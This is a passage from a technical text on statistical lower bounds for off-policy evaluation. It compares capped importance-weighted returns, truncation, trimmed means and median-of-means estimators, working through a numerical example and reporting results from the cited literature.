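The table compares this minimum error with the margin of Cantelli's inequality, which applies to the ordinary average.

| T | σ | Minimum error, δ = 0.05 | Cantelli margin, δ = 0.05 | Minimum error, δ = 0.001 | Cantelli margin, δ = 0.001 |
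|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.55 | 0.079 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 23.3 | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.61 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 117 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 37 |

The minimum error covers mistakes in both directions, but it is little different for a certificate, which only has to avoid overestimates. Devroye and colleagues cite Catoni's result that, even for normal data, no estimator can keep overestimates below 1.645σ/√n at δ = 0.05, which is 0.075 at T = 1. For small δ, the limit approaches σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

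There is clearly room for improvement at T = 1, especially for small δ, and the median-of-means and Catoni estimators come within a constant factor of the minimum. At T = 3, no estimator that relies on the variance alone can help, because an error of 2.0 is larger than the whole range of possible success rates. Anderson's bound of 0.26 at T = 3 does not contradict this, because it also relies on returns never being negative, which excludes the second distribution in the proof.

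The limit is worse if the variance is infinite. Suppose that the evaluator knows only M, the average of |X − V|^α for some α between 1 and 2. For the two distributions above, M is close to c^α·p when p is small, so the error becomes approximately

pc ≈ M^(1/α) · (ln(1/δ) / n)^((α−1)/α)

Devroye and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on this rate, and median-of-means attains it up to a constant. Reducing the error tenfold takes a million times as much data when α = 1.2. Metelli and colleagues' bound for the plain weighted average already has the same power of n, so a robust estimator can improve the dependence on δ but not the rate in n.

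A lower moment can be worth using even when the variance is finite. At T = 3, replacing the variance with the moment of order 1.5 reduces the minimum error from 2.0 to about 0.9, but this is still too large to be useful for a success rate.

### Why the estimator depends on δ

Estimators with sub-Gaussian error exist for every distribution with finite variance, but each one is built for a particular δ. Lugosi and Mendelson show why, using logs of rare-event counts. Suppose a log contains exactly c events, and the expected total is 1 under one distribution and c under another. If the counts are Poisson, the events are spread over the records in the same way under both distributions, so an estimator can't determine which one produced the log.

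When the logged values total c, the estimator has to return roughly c/n at a moderate δ, because that total is quite normal under the second distribution. Under the first, the correct answer is 1/n and a total of c is very unlikely, but its probability still exceeds a sufficiently small δ. At that δ, the error of an estimate near c/n is larger than a sub-Gaussian bound allows. To meet the bound at both confidence levels, the estimator would have to return roughly c/n at one and a value closer to 1/n at the other, from the same data.

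The simplified proof uses extremely small values of δ. Devroye and colleagues prove more generally that if the evaluator knows only that the variance is finite, no single estimator is sub-Gaussian over any non-trivial range of δ. Such an estimator does exist if the evaluator knows the variance to within a constant factor, although its error bound grows with the uncertainty about the standard deviation. Such an estimator also exists if the kurtosis is bounded.

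An evaluator using one of these δ-specific estimators should therefore choose δ before analysing the log. Moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence requires recomputing both the estimate and the margin. Trying several levels and reporting the most attractive result would also invalidate the stated error probability.

### Where a variance bound can come from

With scores between 0 and 1, a limit on E[w²] also limits the variance. For one-step decisions, an evaluator who knows both policies can calculate the second moment of the weights at each logged context x:

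m(x) = Σₐ π(a|x)² / π₀(a|x)

The average of m(x) over all contexts is E[w²]. The sum in m(x) covers every action, including any missing from the log. In the running example with T = 1, m(x) is 25.25 for every context, even if action B never appears in the log.

The calculation requires the logging policy's probabilities for all actions, so it is worth keeping the policy itself along with the log. Ordinary importance weighting requires those probabilities only for the actions in the data, as Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021) point out in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*.

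The logged contexts are only a sample, but the resulting error is easy to control if the logging policy gives every available action some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, m(x) always lies between 1 and 100. If m(x) averages 25.25 over the log, Hoeffding's inequality with an error probability of 0.01 gives an upper limit of 26.75 on E[w²]. Using the remaining 0.04 for Cantelli's inequality, the evaluator can certify a success rate of 0.60, compared with 0.63 if E[w²] were known exactly. An evaluator who used the limit of 100 instead of calculating m(x) could certify only 0.41.

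A language model has too many possible replies to compute the sum. But E[w²] also equals the average weight under the target policy, so the evaluator can estimate it by having the new model answer logged prompts and averaging the weights of those answers, without showing them to anyone. If the three actions at T = 3 were parts of a single reply, one sampled reply in eight would have the weight of 125,000 that almost no log contains. This estimate is good for detecting a problem, but a guaranteed upper limit would again require bounding the mean of a non-negative quantity from above, which is impossible without an assumption such as a known maximum.

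For a sequence of decisions, the second moment also depends on how the environment responds. In the running example, it is 16,103 for three steps, but with the same two policies it would be only about 33 if action B always ended the episode. To tell which case applies, the evaluator has to know what happens after B, and a log of 10,000 three-step episodes contains only about three with more than one B.

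A worst-case bound avoids this question but can be very loose. If m is at most K for every possible history, E[w²] is at most K^T, which is 16,103 here even if B always ends the episode. Budde and colleagues met a similar problem when they used structural facts to bound the effect of long simulation runs. For a system with just five states and no transition probability below 0.05, they could ignore only runs longer than 500 million steps.

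Estimating E[w²] from the logged weights is circular, because it again requires an upper bound on the mean of a nonnegative variable, in this case the squared weight. Chen's notes list the variance among the quantities that no procedure can bound from above under the Bahadur–Savage conditions.

Chandak and colleagues construct guaranteed intervals for a different variance, that of the target policy's own scores. Their method assumes bounded scores and relies on importance weights, and they warn that their estimator's variance grows exponentially with sequence length.

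For long sequences, the most defensible limit on the second moment probably comes from the design of the policies. If the target policy never takes an action more than 1.05 times as often as the logging policy would in the same situation, the second moment after T steps is at most 1.05^T, which is about 2.7 for 20 steps but about 17,000 for 200.

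## Truncating large weighted returns

At T = 2, the empirical Bernstein bound is vacuous because its margin includes the largest possible weight, 2,500, even though successes with that weight occur less than once per 10,000 episodes. If the evaluator caps every weighted return at 25 before averaging, 25 replaces 2,500 in the margin. The cap lowers the average because some successes count for less than they should, but this can't invalidate a lower bound.

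### Capping, discarding and trimming

"Truncation" can mean several operations, and researchers use "clipping" and "trimming" for more than one of them. The table shows what each operation does, with a threshold of 25, to a record with weight 100 and score 0.5, whose weighted return is 50.

| Operation | What the record contributes | Effect on the average of non-negative returns |
|---|---|---|
| Capping the return | 25 | never raises it |
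| Capping the weight alone | 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 | never raises it |
| Discarding a return or weight above the threshold | 0 | never raises it |
| Trimming a number of records at both ends | nothing, if it ranks among the largest; the record count also falls | may raise or lower it |

When scores lie between 0 and 1, capping the weighted return preserves at least as much of it as capping the weight. For example, a record with weight 100 and score 0.1 has a weighted return of 10. A cap of 25 on the return leaves it unchanged, while the same cap on the weight reduces the return to 2.5. For pass-or-fail scores, both caps give the same result.

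Bottou and colleagues discard a record, by setting its weight to zero, if the weight reaches a limit R. They report very consistent results in practice when R is the fifth-largest weight in the log. That rule suits continuous weights like theirs. In the running example, many records share the same weight. At T = 1 the fifth-largest weight is 50, so the rule would discard every episode with action B, and the estimate would drop from 0.85 to about 0.42.

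When an episode has several actions, the evaluator can also cap the ratio at each step before multiplying. The reinforcement-learning algorithms Retrace and V-trace do this, but *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) argues against it. Capping the weight of the whole episode causes a bias no larger than the share of the target policy's behaviour that the cap removes. Capping each step removes some of that behaviour wherever the two policies differ, before ratios above and below 1 can offset each other. The paper derives a minimum for the resulting bias, which more data cannot reduce. With a cap of 1 per step, an estimate of the target policy's costs omits everything that policy adds to the logging policy's costs.

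In the running example with T = 3, capping whole-episode returns at 13 leaves an average of 0.43. To keep the episode weight below 13 with equal caps at each step, the evaluator would have to cap each ratio at about 2.35, and the average would be only 0.12.

### A lower bound from capped returns

Thomas and colleagues use capping to construct a guaranteed lower bound. As before, X₁, …, Xₙ are the weighted returns. Choose a cap c without looking at them, and let Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). The argument then goes as follows:

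1. Yᵢ is never larger than Xᵢ, so the mean of the capped returns is at most V.
2. Yᵢ always lies between 0 and c, so the empirical Bernstein inequality applies to the capped returns, with c as the largest possible value.
3. The inequality gives a number that is below the mean of the capped returns with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever that holds, the number is also below V.

Written out for a single cap, their Theorem 1 is

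L = Ȳ − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where Ȳ and s² are now the average and sample variance of the capped returns. The theorem requires independent, non-negative returns and a fixed c. The evaluator doesn't need to know the largest weight or the variance.

The theorem doesn't require overlap. If the logging policy never takes some of the target policy's actions and scores are non-negative, the weighted returns have a mean below V, so the bound is looser but still valid. Unlike Anderson's inequality, the theorem also applies to a log pooled from several logging policies. For such logs, Thomas and colleagues allow a separate cap cᵢ for each record and weight the records in proportion to 1/cᵢ.

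The evaluator can get an upper limit on expected harm in the same way by using the score 1 − C, as long as they subtract before weighting. Thomas (2015) also advises this order in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

### The trade-off in choosing the cap

A low cap removes much of the value, and a high cap widens the margin. At T = 2, the bound is 0.34 with a cap of 10, 0.53 with a cap of 25, 0.47 with a cap of 100, and vacuous with a cap of 1,000.

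A short calculation shows when a higher cap helps. Suppose that k records lie above the current cap. Raising the cap by a small amount h adds kh/n to the average. It adds at most h/n times √(2k ln(2/δ)) + (7/3) ln(2/δ) to the margin, ignoring the difference between n and n − 1. A higher cap therefore gives a better bound whenever

k > √(2k ln(2/δ)) + (7/3) ln(2/δ)

At δ = 0.05, this means at least 22 records, however long the log is. The evaluator can safely raise the cap above values that many records reach, but can't safely raise it just to fit one or two extreme records.

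In the running example, the best cap is the largest weight that appears reasonably often in the log. The bounds below do not account for the data needed to choose the cap.

| T | Best cap | Mean of the capped returns | Capped bound, δ = 0.05 | Capped bound, δ = 0.001 | Uncapped empirical Bernstein, δ = 0.05 | Anderson, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
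| 2 | about 25 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 | vacuous | 0.30 |
| 3 | about 13 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 | vacuous | 0.26 |

At T = 1 the best cap equals the largest possible weight, so capping changes nothing. At T = 2 and T = 3 capping makes a useless bound informative, and the bound loosens only slightly when δ falls from 0.05 to 0.001.

A log with an effective sample size of 0.6 can support a certificate at T = 3 because the capped bound relies almost entirely on episodes with at most one B action and counts almost nothing from the rest. Those episodes make up half of the target policy's behaviour. If the system failed in every episode with two or more B actions, most logs would look nearly the same, but its true success rate would be 0.425, so the certificate of 0.36 would still be true.

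For a fixed cap, more data can raise the bound only as far as the mean of the capped returns. At T = 2 this limit is 0.64, and a cap of 2,500 gives a better bound only when the log has more than about 220,000 episodes.

Li likewise found no benefit from capping when the weights were already limited to 50. In that benchmark, the median change in error was zero at every cap tested, and a cap of 10 helped in at most a quarter of the settings. Errors were larger where the maximum weight was larger, but Li attributes both to poor overlap, which capping can't fix. Li still recommends capping weights that aren't already limited. *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that truncation improved accuracy in its policy-evaluation test, though one of its two truncated estimators did no better than plain reweighting in large samples.

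Point estimates can also be much less sensitive to the cap than certificates. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which studies advertising systems and estimates the weights with a classifier, compared caps in simulations with known true values. Caps of 10, 20 and 100 gave average errors within 0.52 percentage points of one another. A certificate adds a margin proportional to the cap, so raising the cap can make the bound too loose to be useful even when the estimate hardly changes.

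### Why the cap needs its own data

The best cap depends on the unknown distribution, so the evaluator has to estimate it from data. Thomas and colleagues set aside a random 5% of the log. For each candidate cap, they use the average and variance of the capped returns in this sample to predict the bound that the other 95% would give. They pick the cap with the highest predicted bound, require it to be at least 1, and compute the actual bound from only the remaining records. The cap is random but independent of the returns it will limit, so the theorem still applies.

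In the running example, the split lowers the bound by less than 0.01 at every T if the pilot sample leads to the best cap. Thomas's later dissertation sets aside a fifth of the data, which would lower the three bounds to 0.66, 0.51 and 0.35.

A small pilot sample can lead the procedure to choose too large a cap. At T = 2, about 4% of pilot samples with 500 episodes contain a successful episode with two B actions. The procedure then typically chooses a cap of around 130 instead of 25, and the bound drops to about 0.43. The certificate is looser, but its coverage guarantee still holds.

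Choosing the cap with the same data used to compute the bound invalidates the guarantee. Suppose an evaluator computes the bound with twenty caps and reports the highest result. The reported bound is false whenever any of the twenty exceeds V. If each is false in 5% of logs and no two are false in the same log, the reported bound is false in every log.

Choosing the cap after seeing the scores probably does much less harm in practice when all records share one cap, because empirical Bernstein bounds are cautious and the capped returns often have a mean well below V. With separate caps, however, the method can fail completely. Suppose the two policies are identical, so every weight is 1, and the system succeeds half the time. After seeing the scores, an evaluator sets a cap of 1 for each success and 1,000,000 for each failure. Records count in proportion to 1/cᵢ, so the failures almost disappear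 from the average. With 10,000 records, the formula gives a certified success rate of about 0.97 in practically every log, although the true rate is 0.5.

Thomas identifies the two steps where the proof fails. Caps that depend on other records make the capped returns no longer independent, and a cap that depends on its own record introduces a covariance that the proof omits. The same objection applies to setting R to the fifth-largest weight in the log. Bottou and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the theory calls for choosing R before seeing the data.

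Instead of splitting the log, an evaluator can fix a short list of caps in advance and divide δ among them. With ten caps, each bound uses δ = 0.005, and the bound at T = 2 is 0.49, compared with 0.53 after the split. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021) apply this correction when choosing among three candidate policies. They describe tuning the truncation level as a hard problem without good practical solutions.

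### The mountain-car and marketing tests

Thomas and colleagues compared the capped bound with other bounds on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. They used 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps each. The average weighted return was 0.191, while the largest observed was about 316 and the largest possible was about 2.5 billion.

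The policies that produce that enormous limit are quite similar, because a ratio just under 3 at every step is enough to reach it over 20 steps. Thomas and colleagues found the largest ratio for any single action by brute-force search and assumed it could occur at every step, since ruling this out would require detailed knowledge of the task.

| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Capped returns (Theorem 1) | 0.154 |
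| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The last two figures correspond to a largest return of about 1.5 billion, somewhat below the stated 10^9.4, but this doesn't change the comparison. With the best cap, around 100, the part of the margin that depends on the range is about 0.009, and most of the gap between 0.191 and 0.154 comes from the variance and the value above the cap.

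The marketing test was closer to a real release decision. A simulator trained on a company's data described each visitor by 31 features, and the policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times. Visitors clicked at about 0.4% of steps, so most trajectories had a return of zero. The capped bound produced the certificates described earlier of 0.077 clicks per visitor from 2 million trajectories and 0.0803 from 5 million. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with logs of up to about 20 million trajectories.

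They then ran the new policy in the simulator for another million trajectories and recomputed the bound from all 6 million. The paper gives the result as 0.81, almost certainly a misprint for 0.081. A certificate could stay useful after release in the same way, with direct observations added to the old log. However, each of the three bounds has its own 5% error probability, so a claim that all three hold would need a stricter δ for each.

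Thomas repeated the exercise with data from a different company and at most 10 steps per visitor. The log had only 100,000 trajectories, 90% of them from the existing policy and 10% from one that chose advertisements at random. The existing policy had a click rate of 0.432%, the new policy's true rate was 0.496%, and the capped bound was 0.447%. Thomas reduced the spread by weighting each click using only the actions up to that point. This result from 100,000 visitors is encouraging, but it depends on short episodes and two fairly similar policies.

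These bounds are also more conservative than their stated confidence level requires. In a simulation with a skewed distribution and samples of between 5 and 2,000 records, Thomas computed the capped bound a million times at each sample size. It never exceeded the true mean, although a 95% bound could have done so 50,000 times at each size. In tests on a small navigation task, the capped bound was tighter than the discarding rule of Bottou and colleagues in every setting, even though that rule has no finite-sample guarantee. Thomas attributes this to the better choice of threshold but notes that capping instead of discarding may also have helped. Anderson's bound was sometimes better with very little data, when both were loose. An evaluator who is unsure which bound will be higher can compute each at δ/2 and report the higher one.

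### Paying for the bias in a two-sided bound

An interval for V also needs an upper end, which must account for the value lost to truncation. If scores lie between 0 and M, Bottou and colleagues bound this loss using the weights alone. The weights average 1 under overlap, so if they average W once the discarded records' weights are set to zero, those records account for a share 1 − W of the target policy's behaviour and add at most M(1 − W) to its expected score.

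With unlimited data and a threshold just above 25, the interval at T = 2 would run from 0.64 to 0.89. At T = 3, with a threshold just above 13, it would run from about 0.43 to 0.93. Collecting more records under the same logging policy wouldn't narrow these intervals unless the evaluator also raised the threshold. Bottou and colleagues therefore check where most of an interval's width comes from. If it comes from the discarded share, the logging policy should explore more, but if it comes from sampling error, a longer log is enough.

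For harm scores between 0 and 1, the upper end of this interval is equivalent to scoring the absence of harm. With w̄ as the truncated weight, the two parts add up to

w̄·C + (1 − w̄) = 1 − w̄·(1 − C)

so the evaluator can bound one average instead of two. At T = 3, the capped certificate of 0.36 limits expected harm to 0.64, compared with 0.74 from Anderson's inequality.

If the scores have no known maximum, the evaluator needs a limit on a moment instead. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, study a program that repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. Suppose that E|X|^α is at most u, for some α between 1 and 2. Their estimator counts the t-th record as zero if its absolute value exceeds

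(ut / ln(1/δ))^(1/α)

and divides the sum by n. The threshold rises with t because a longer record can tolerate larger values. In each direction, the error is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

4u^(1/α) · (ln(1/δ) / n)^((α−1)/α)

The proof bounds bias and random error separately. For α = 2, discarding values above B causes a bias of at most u/B, because a bounded second moment limits how much the tail can contribute to the mean. Averaged over the rising thresholds, this bias contributes 2 to the constant of 4. Bernstein's inequality for the remaining values contributes √2 + 1/3, or about 1.75, and the total of about 3.75 is rounded up to 4.

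At T = 1, with u = E[w²] = 25.25, the margin is 0.35. The truncated average is typically 0.84, so the lower bound is 0.49. Weighted returns are never negative, so a lower bound needs no allowance for the truncation bias. Keeping only the 1.75 in the margin raises the bound to 0.69. The capped bound is about the same, at 0.68, and does not require a limit on the second moment.

At T = 2, the margin is 0.76 even without the bias term, and the bound is vacuous. The thresholds are designed to work for any distribution with the given second moment. They reach about 1,460 by the end of the log, although a cap of 25 would have been far better.

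Truncation is also centred on zero. Adding a constant to every return could change which records cross the threshold, and the estimate would not simply rise by that constant. Bubeck and colleagues call this choice of centre quite arbitrary and see it as a reason to prefer other estimators. But zero is the natural centre for non-negative returns, and the one-sided argument depends on it.

### The trimmed mean

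The trimmed mean removes the k smallest and k largest records and averages the rest. It doesn't require a fixed threshold, but its bias is no longer always downward, because removing the smallest records raises the average. A certificate therefore requires an assumption such as a known variance, even when returns are non-negative.

Statisticians developed trimming largely for data in which the extreme values may be errors. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) cites an older comparison on real datasets in which removing 10% at each end was often among the best methods. Trimming weighted returns this way would be a mistake. At T = 1, it would remove all the successful episodes with B, which are rare but account for half of the target policy's value, and leave an average of 0.47.

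Trimming for a guarantee removes far fewer records. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a version that splits the log into two halves of m records each. One half sets a lower and an upper threshold, and the estimator moves any value in the other half that lies outside them to the nearest threshold. This is really capping at both ends, though they call it a trimmed mean. The thresholds are the values ranked (16/3) ln(8/δ) from each end, or about 27th at δ = 0.05. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

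9σ · √(ln(8/δ) / m)

This bound has the sub-Gaussian form, but its constant of 9 makes it vacuous here. With m = 5,000, the margin is 1.3 at T = 1, 6.7 at T = 2 and 34 at T = 3. An evaluator would need about 60 times as much data to match the capped bound's margin at T = 1.

The estimate is much better than this margin suggests. At T = 1, each half of the log typically contains more than 40 successful episodes with B. The 27th-largest return is then 50, so the cap changes nothing and the estimator is the average of 5,000 records. The cap is typically about 25 at T = 2 and 13 at T = 3, the same values that work best in the theorem of Thomas and colleagues. The margin is large because the proof has to cover every distribution with the given variance and can't use the fact that returns are non-negative.

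Oliveira and colleagues prove a guarantee for the ordinary trimmed mean that doesn't require splitting the data. The trimmed mean removes ln(4/δ) values, rounded up, from each end, which is 5 at δ = 0.05 and 9 at δ = 0.001. Their general margin is about 41σ/√n at 95% confidence, or 1.9 at T = 1.

Oliveira and colleagues also prove that the constant is close to the best possible if a moment of order above 2 is suitably bounded. But at T = 1, where the kurtosis is about 115, their condition would require almost 4 trillion records. They describe the constants in this result as too large to be practically meaningful.

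The main advantage of the trimmed mean is that it tolerates corrupted records. If up to a share ε of the log may be arbitrarily wrong, Oliveira and colleagues remove about εn further records at each end, and the error is of the smallest possible order. But protection against corruption can conflict with reweighting. To allow for 1% of corrupted records at T = 1, an evaluator would remove 105 records from each end. The log contains only about 85 successful episodes with B, so trimming would remove them all and the average would fall to 0.43.

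## Median-of-means estimation

To compute a median-of-means estimate, the evaluator splits the log into blocks, averages the weighted returns in each block and takes the median of those averages. No record is capped or removed. One enormous return can distort the average of its own block, but the median barely moves as long as most other blocks have accurate averages.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

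For an error probability δ, the procedure is:

1. Set k = ⌈8 ln(1/δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
2. Divide the n records into k blocks of m = n/k records each, without looking at the scores.
3. Compute the average weighted return Zⱼ of each block.
4. Report the median of Z₁, …, Z_k.

Lugosi and Mendelson prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the result differs from V by at most

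σ · √(32 ln(1/δ) / n)

The proof starts with a single block, whose average has mean V and variance σ²/m. A block is bad if its average differs from V by more than 2σ/√m. By Chebyshev's inequality, this happens with probability at most 1/4.

The median can miss V by more than 2σ/√m only if at least half of the blocks are bad. The blocks are independent, so the number of bad ones behaves at worst like the number of heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. We expect k/4 heads, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of k/2 or more by e^(−k/8). The choice of k makes this bound at most δ. Replacing m with n/(8 ln(1/δ)) in 2σ/√m then gives the stated error, apart from rounding.

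The blocks can have different distributions. Devroye and colleagues state the key lemma for independent averages with the same mean and a common upper bound on their variances, so the method also works for a log pooled from several logging policies.

With δ = 0.05, the running example at T = 1 has 24 blocks of about 417 episodes each. The margin is 4.55 × 0.098, or about 0.45, so the lower bound is about 0.40. The margins at T = 2 and T = 3 are 2.3 and 11.5, so both lower bounds are vacuous.

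### The estimate does not need σ, but the bound does

None of the four steps uses the variance. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026), which uses the method to learn prices, notes that only the number of blocks enters the estimator. The estimate can therefore be computed without knowing σ, but a certificate also needs a margin, which is proportional to σ. Two logs could give the same estimate of 0.85 with margins of 0.45 and 45.

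As with Cantelli's inequality, the evaluator can replace σ² with an upper limit obtained from outside the log. Using E[w²] = 25.25 at T = 1 widens the margin to 0.49 and lowers the bound to 0.36.

Minsker and Strawn (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation*, suggest estimating the standard deviation of a block average from the typical distance between the block averages and their median. This works when the averages are close to normally distributed, but at T = 3 the estimate would be much too low. About nine blocks in ten contain no successful episode with two or more B actions, and their averages vary by only about 0.1, whereas the true standard deviation of a block average is 5.7.

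### Why Chebyshev's inequality is often better

The two-sided Chebyshev bound for the ordinary average has a margin of σ/√(δn). The margin for median-of-means is 2σ√(k/n), which is smaller only if 4k is less than 1/δ. At δ = 0.05, 4k is 96 and 1/δ is 20, so the margin is 0.45 for median-of-means and 0.20 for the ordinary average. Median-of-means has the smaller margin once δ falls below about 0.006.

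Each block has only 1/k of the data, so with 24 blocks, the standard deviation of each block's average is almost five times that of the overall average. However, k grows only logarithmically in 1/δ as δ shrinks. At δ = 0.001, 4k is 224, while 1/δ is 1,000.

Part of the loss comes from the proof rather than the estimator. With 24 blocks, each bad with probability 1/4, the exact chance that at least half are bad is 0.7%, well below the permitted 5%. The lemma from Devroye and colleagues gives a margin of 0.43 with three blocks.

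A certificate can do better still, because only overestimates make it false. The evaluator can apply Cantelli's inequality to each block and use the exact binomial probability. For an odd number of blocks k, let p be the probability at which k tosses give at least (k + 1)/2 heads with probability exactly δ. The margin is then

σ · √((1 − p)k / (pn))

With k = 1, this is Cantelli's inequality for the whole log. The table shows the resulting bounds at T = 1. The last row uses the best number of blocks greater than one.

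| Method | Lower bound, δ = 0.05 | Lower bound, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Cantelli, whole log | 0.65 | vacuous |
| Median-of-means, standard proof | 0.40 (24 blocks) | 0.17 (56 blocks) |
| Median-of-means, overestimates only | 0.65 (3 blocks) | 0.45 (11 blocks) |

With the sharper calculation, splitting the log starts to help at a δ of about 0.05 instead of 0.006. The evaluator still has to choose the number of blocks before seeing the scores. At δ = 0.001, the capped bound of Thomas and colleagues is higher, at 0.58, and does not require σ.

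### How skew moves the median

These bounds start from 0.85 by convention, but the median of the block averages is usually lower because weighted returns are skewed to the right. Most blocks get fewer large weights than average, and a few get many more.

At T = 1 the effect is mild. A block contains 3.5 successful B episodes on average, and each adds 0.12 to the block's mean. In roughly two logs out of three, the median block contains three of these episodes, which gives an estimate of about 0.79. In most of the other logs it contains four, which gives about 0.91.

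At T = 2, a success with weight 2,500 occurs less than once per log on average, so it rarely affects more than one or two of the 24 blocks. It therefore has little effect on the median, and the estimate is about 0.64. At T = 3, the estimate is about 0.43. These estimates nearly equal the averages after capping at 25 and 13, respectively, but the median-of-means margin still depends on the full σ.

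The guarantee still holds when the data are skewed. The median of any distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean, so the median of a block average's distribution is at most σ/√m from V, which is half the margin. For a lower bound on success, skew only makes the bound more conservative.

Using less than the full margin is dangerous for an upper bound on harm. If the evaluator weights failures at T = 3, where the true failure rate is 0.15, the median of the block averages is at most about 0.08 in more than 99% of logs. The ordinary average jumps when the log contains a failure with a large weight, but the median does not.

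Ranking the block averages gives a valid upper limit on the median of their distribution, but not on the mean. The 17th smallest of 24 independent values is at least the median with probability of about 97%, whatever their distribution. Here the median is far below the mean, and the 17th smallest block average is below 0.15 in almost every log.

For non-negative returns, the ordinary average also behaves differently in the two directions. A few huge values can push it far above the mean, but nothing comparable can push it far below. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, prove bounds for variables that cannot exceed a known limit. Changing the sign turns these into bounds for non-negative variables. If X̄ is the average weighted harm and its second moment is at most u, expected harm is, with probability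 at least 1 − δ, at most

X̄ + √(2u ln(1/δ) / n)

Harm scores lie between 0 and 1, so the evaluator can set u = E[w²]. At T = 1 the margin is 0.12, so expected harm is at most 0.27. The corresponding median-of-means result from Eshima and colleagues requires 21 blocks and has a margin of 0.38. Splitting the log therefore makes the bound worse when the danger is underestimating a non-negative quantity. Median-of-means is useful for the opposite error, where an average of weighted successes is too high.

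### Infinite variance

The same proof works without a finite variance. Let M be the average of |X − V|^α for some α between 1 and 2. In a block of m records, the average of |Zⱼ − V|^α is at most 2M·m^(1−α). Markov's inequality then shows that a block average misses V by more than

(8M)^(1/α) · m^(−(α−1)/α)

with probability at most 1/4. The count of bad blocks is unchanged, so this is also the margin for the median. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* gives the argument in this form, and Bubeck and colleagues prove a similar one-sided result with 12 in place of 8.

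The evaluator now has to know M instead of σ. Using the moment of order 1.5 reduces the margin from 11.5 to about 7.3 at T = 3 but increases it from 0.45 to 1.2 at T = 1, so a lower moment is worth using only when the variance is extremely large.

### A sharper bound under a third moment

The standard guarantee ties the number of blocks to a single δ. Minsker and Strawn loosen this tie for distributions with a finite third moment. Let ρ be the average of |X − V|³. For a suitable range of s, the error is, with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−2s), at most

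σ · [1.43 · (ρ/σ³) / m + 3√(s/n)]

The proof replaces Chebyshev's inequality with the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far the distribution of an average can be from normal. A normal distribution is symmetric, so its median equals its mean. The first term in the brackets accounts for the remaining asymmetry, and the second is the sub-Gaussian part. The same estimate can then be used at many confidence levels, and the number of blocks can grow to the order of √n with little loss.

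Their simulation used a right-skewed distribution with a mean of 0.33 and a median of 0.19. The error stayed mostly flat up to about √n blocks, then increased because bias dominated as the blocks got smaller.

The theorem holds only if

0.4748 · (ρ/σ³) / √m + √(s/k) ≤ 0.33

Using larger blocks reduces the first term but leaves fewer blocks, which increases the second. At T = 1, ρ/σ³ is about 10.7, and no number of blocks satisfies the condition for a log of 10,000 episodes at δ = 0.05. The log would need at least about 76,000 episodes. Even then, the margin would be about 0.15, compared with 0.16 from the standard proof. At T = 2, the condition requires about 7.4 million episodes.

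### Variants with better constants

In large samples with moderate tails, median-of-means has a variance π/2 times that of the ordinary average. *Robust and efficient mean estimation* (2020) cites this inefficiency as the method's drawback, alongside its robustness and lack of tuning. Minsker (2022), in *U-statistics of growing order and sub-Gaussian mean estimators with sharp constants*, shows that the margin approaches

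σ · √(π ln(2/δ) / n)

as both the number of blocks and their size grow. At T = 1 this would be 0.16, about a third of the guaranteed margin. However, the remainder that vanishes in the limit depends on the unknown distribution, so 0.16 is not a certified margin.

The same paper studies a version that takes the median of the averages of all subsets of m records. This replaces the constant π with 2, which Catoni's estimator reaches at a finite sample size when σ is known. The proof requires more than about 2.62 finite moments and a distribution with a density. Weighted pass-or-fail scores often have no density because they take only a few values, as in the running example.

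*Efficient median of means estimator* (Minsker, 2023) removes the density requirement and needs only slightly more than two finite moments. The method averages small groups of records, averages many combinations of these groups, and takes the median of those combined averages. This result also has a remainder that depends on the distribution. The new estimator keeps the finite-sample guarantees of ordinary median-of-means, but with the same larger constants.

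### Dependence on the random partition

Shuffling a log changes which records share a block, and so changes the estimate. At T = 1, two partitions of the same 10,000 episodes can easily give 0.79 and 0.91. The guarantee covers one partition chosen independently of the scores, so it is safest to fix the random seed in advance.

Using all subsets removes this dependence, but there are far too many to enumerate. Minsker and Strawn propose drawing ℓ subsets at random, which typically adds an error of order 1/√ℓ. Minsker warns in the 2023 paper that sharp finite-sample bounds for these subsampled versions were not known.

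Orenstein (2019), in *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means*, also criticises the lack of practical guidance on choosing the number of blocks. The proposed alternative gives all n records random weights that add up to 1, computes the weighted average, repeats this many times and takes the median. A formula without any random draws approximates the result:

X̄ − (s/3) · skewness / (n + 2)

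Here s is the sample standard deviation, and the skewness is the sample skewness. The correction lowers the estimate when returns are skewed to the right. Orenstein tested both versions on importance sampling with 1,000 draws, in 30 settings ranging from easy to nearly infinite variance. Both had a smaller mean squared error than the ordinary average in every setting, but a larger bias. The smaller error is good for estimation, but a certificate would still need a margin that covers the bias.

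### Use in off-policy evaluation

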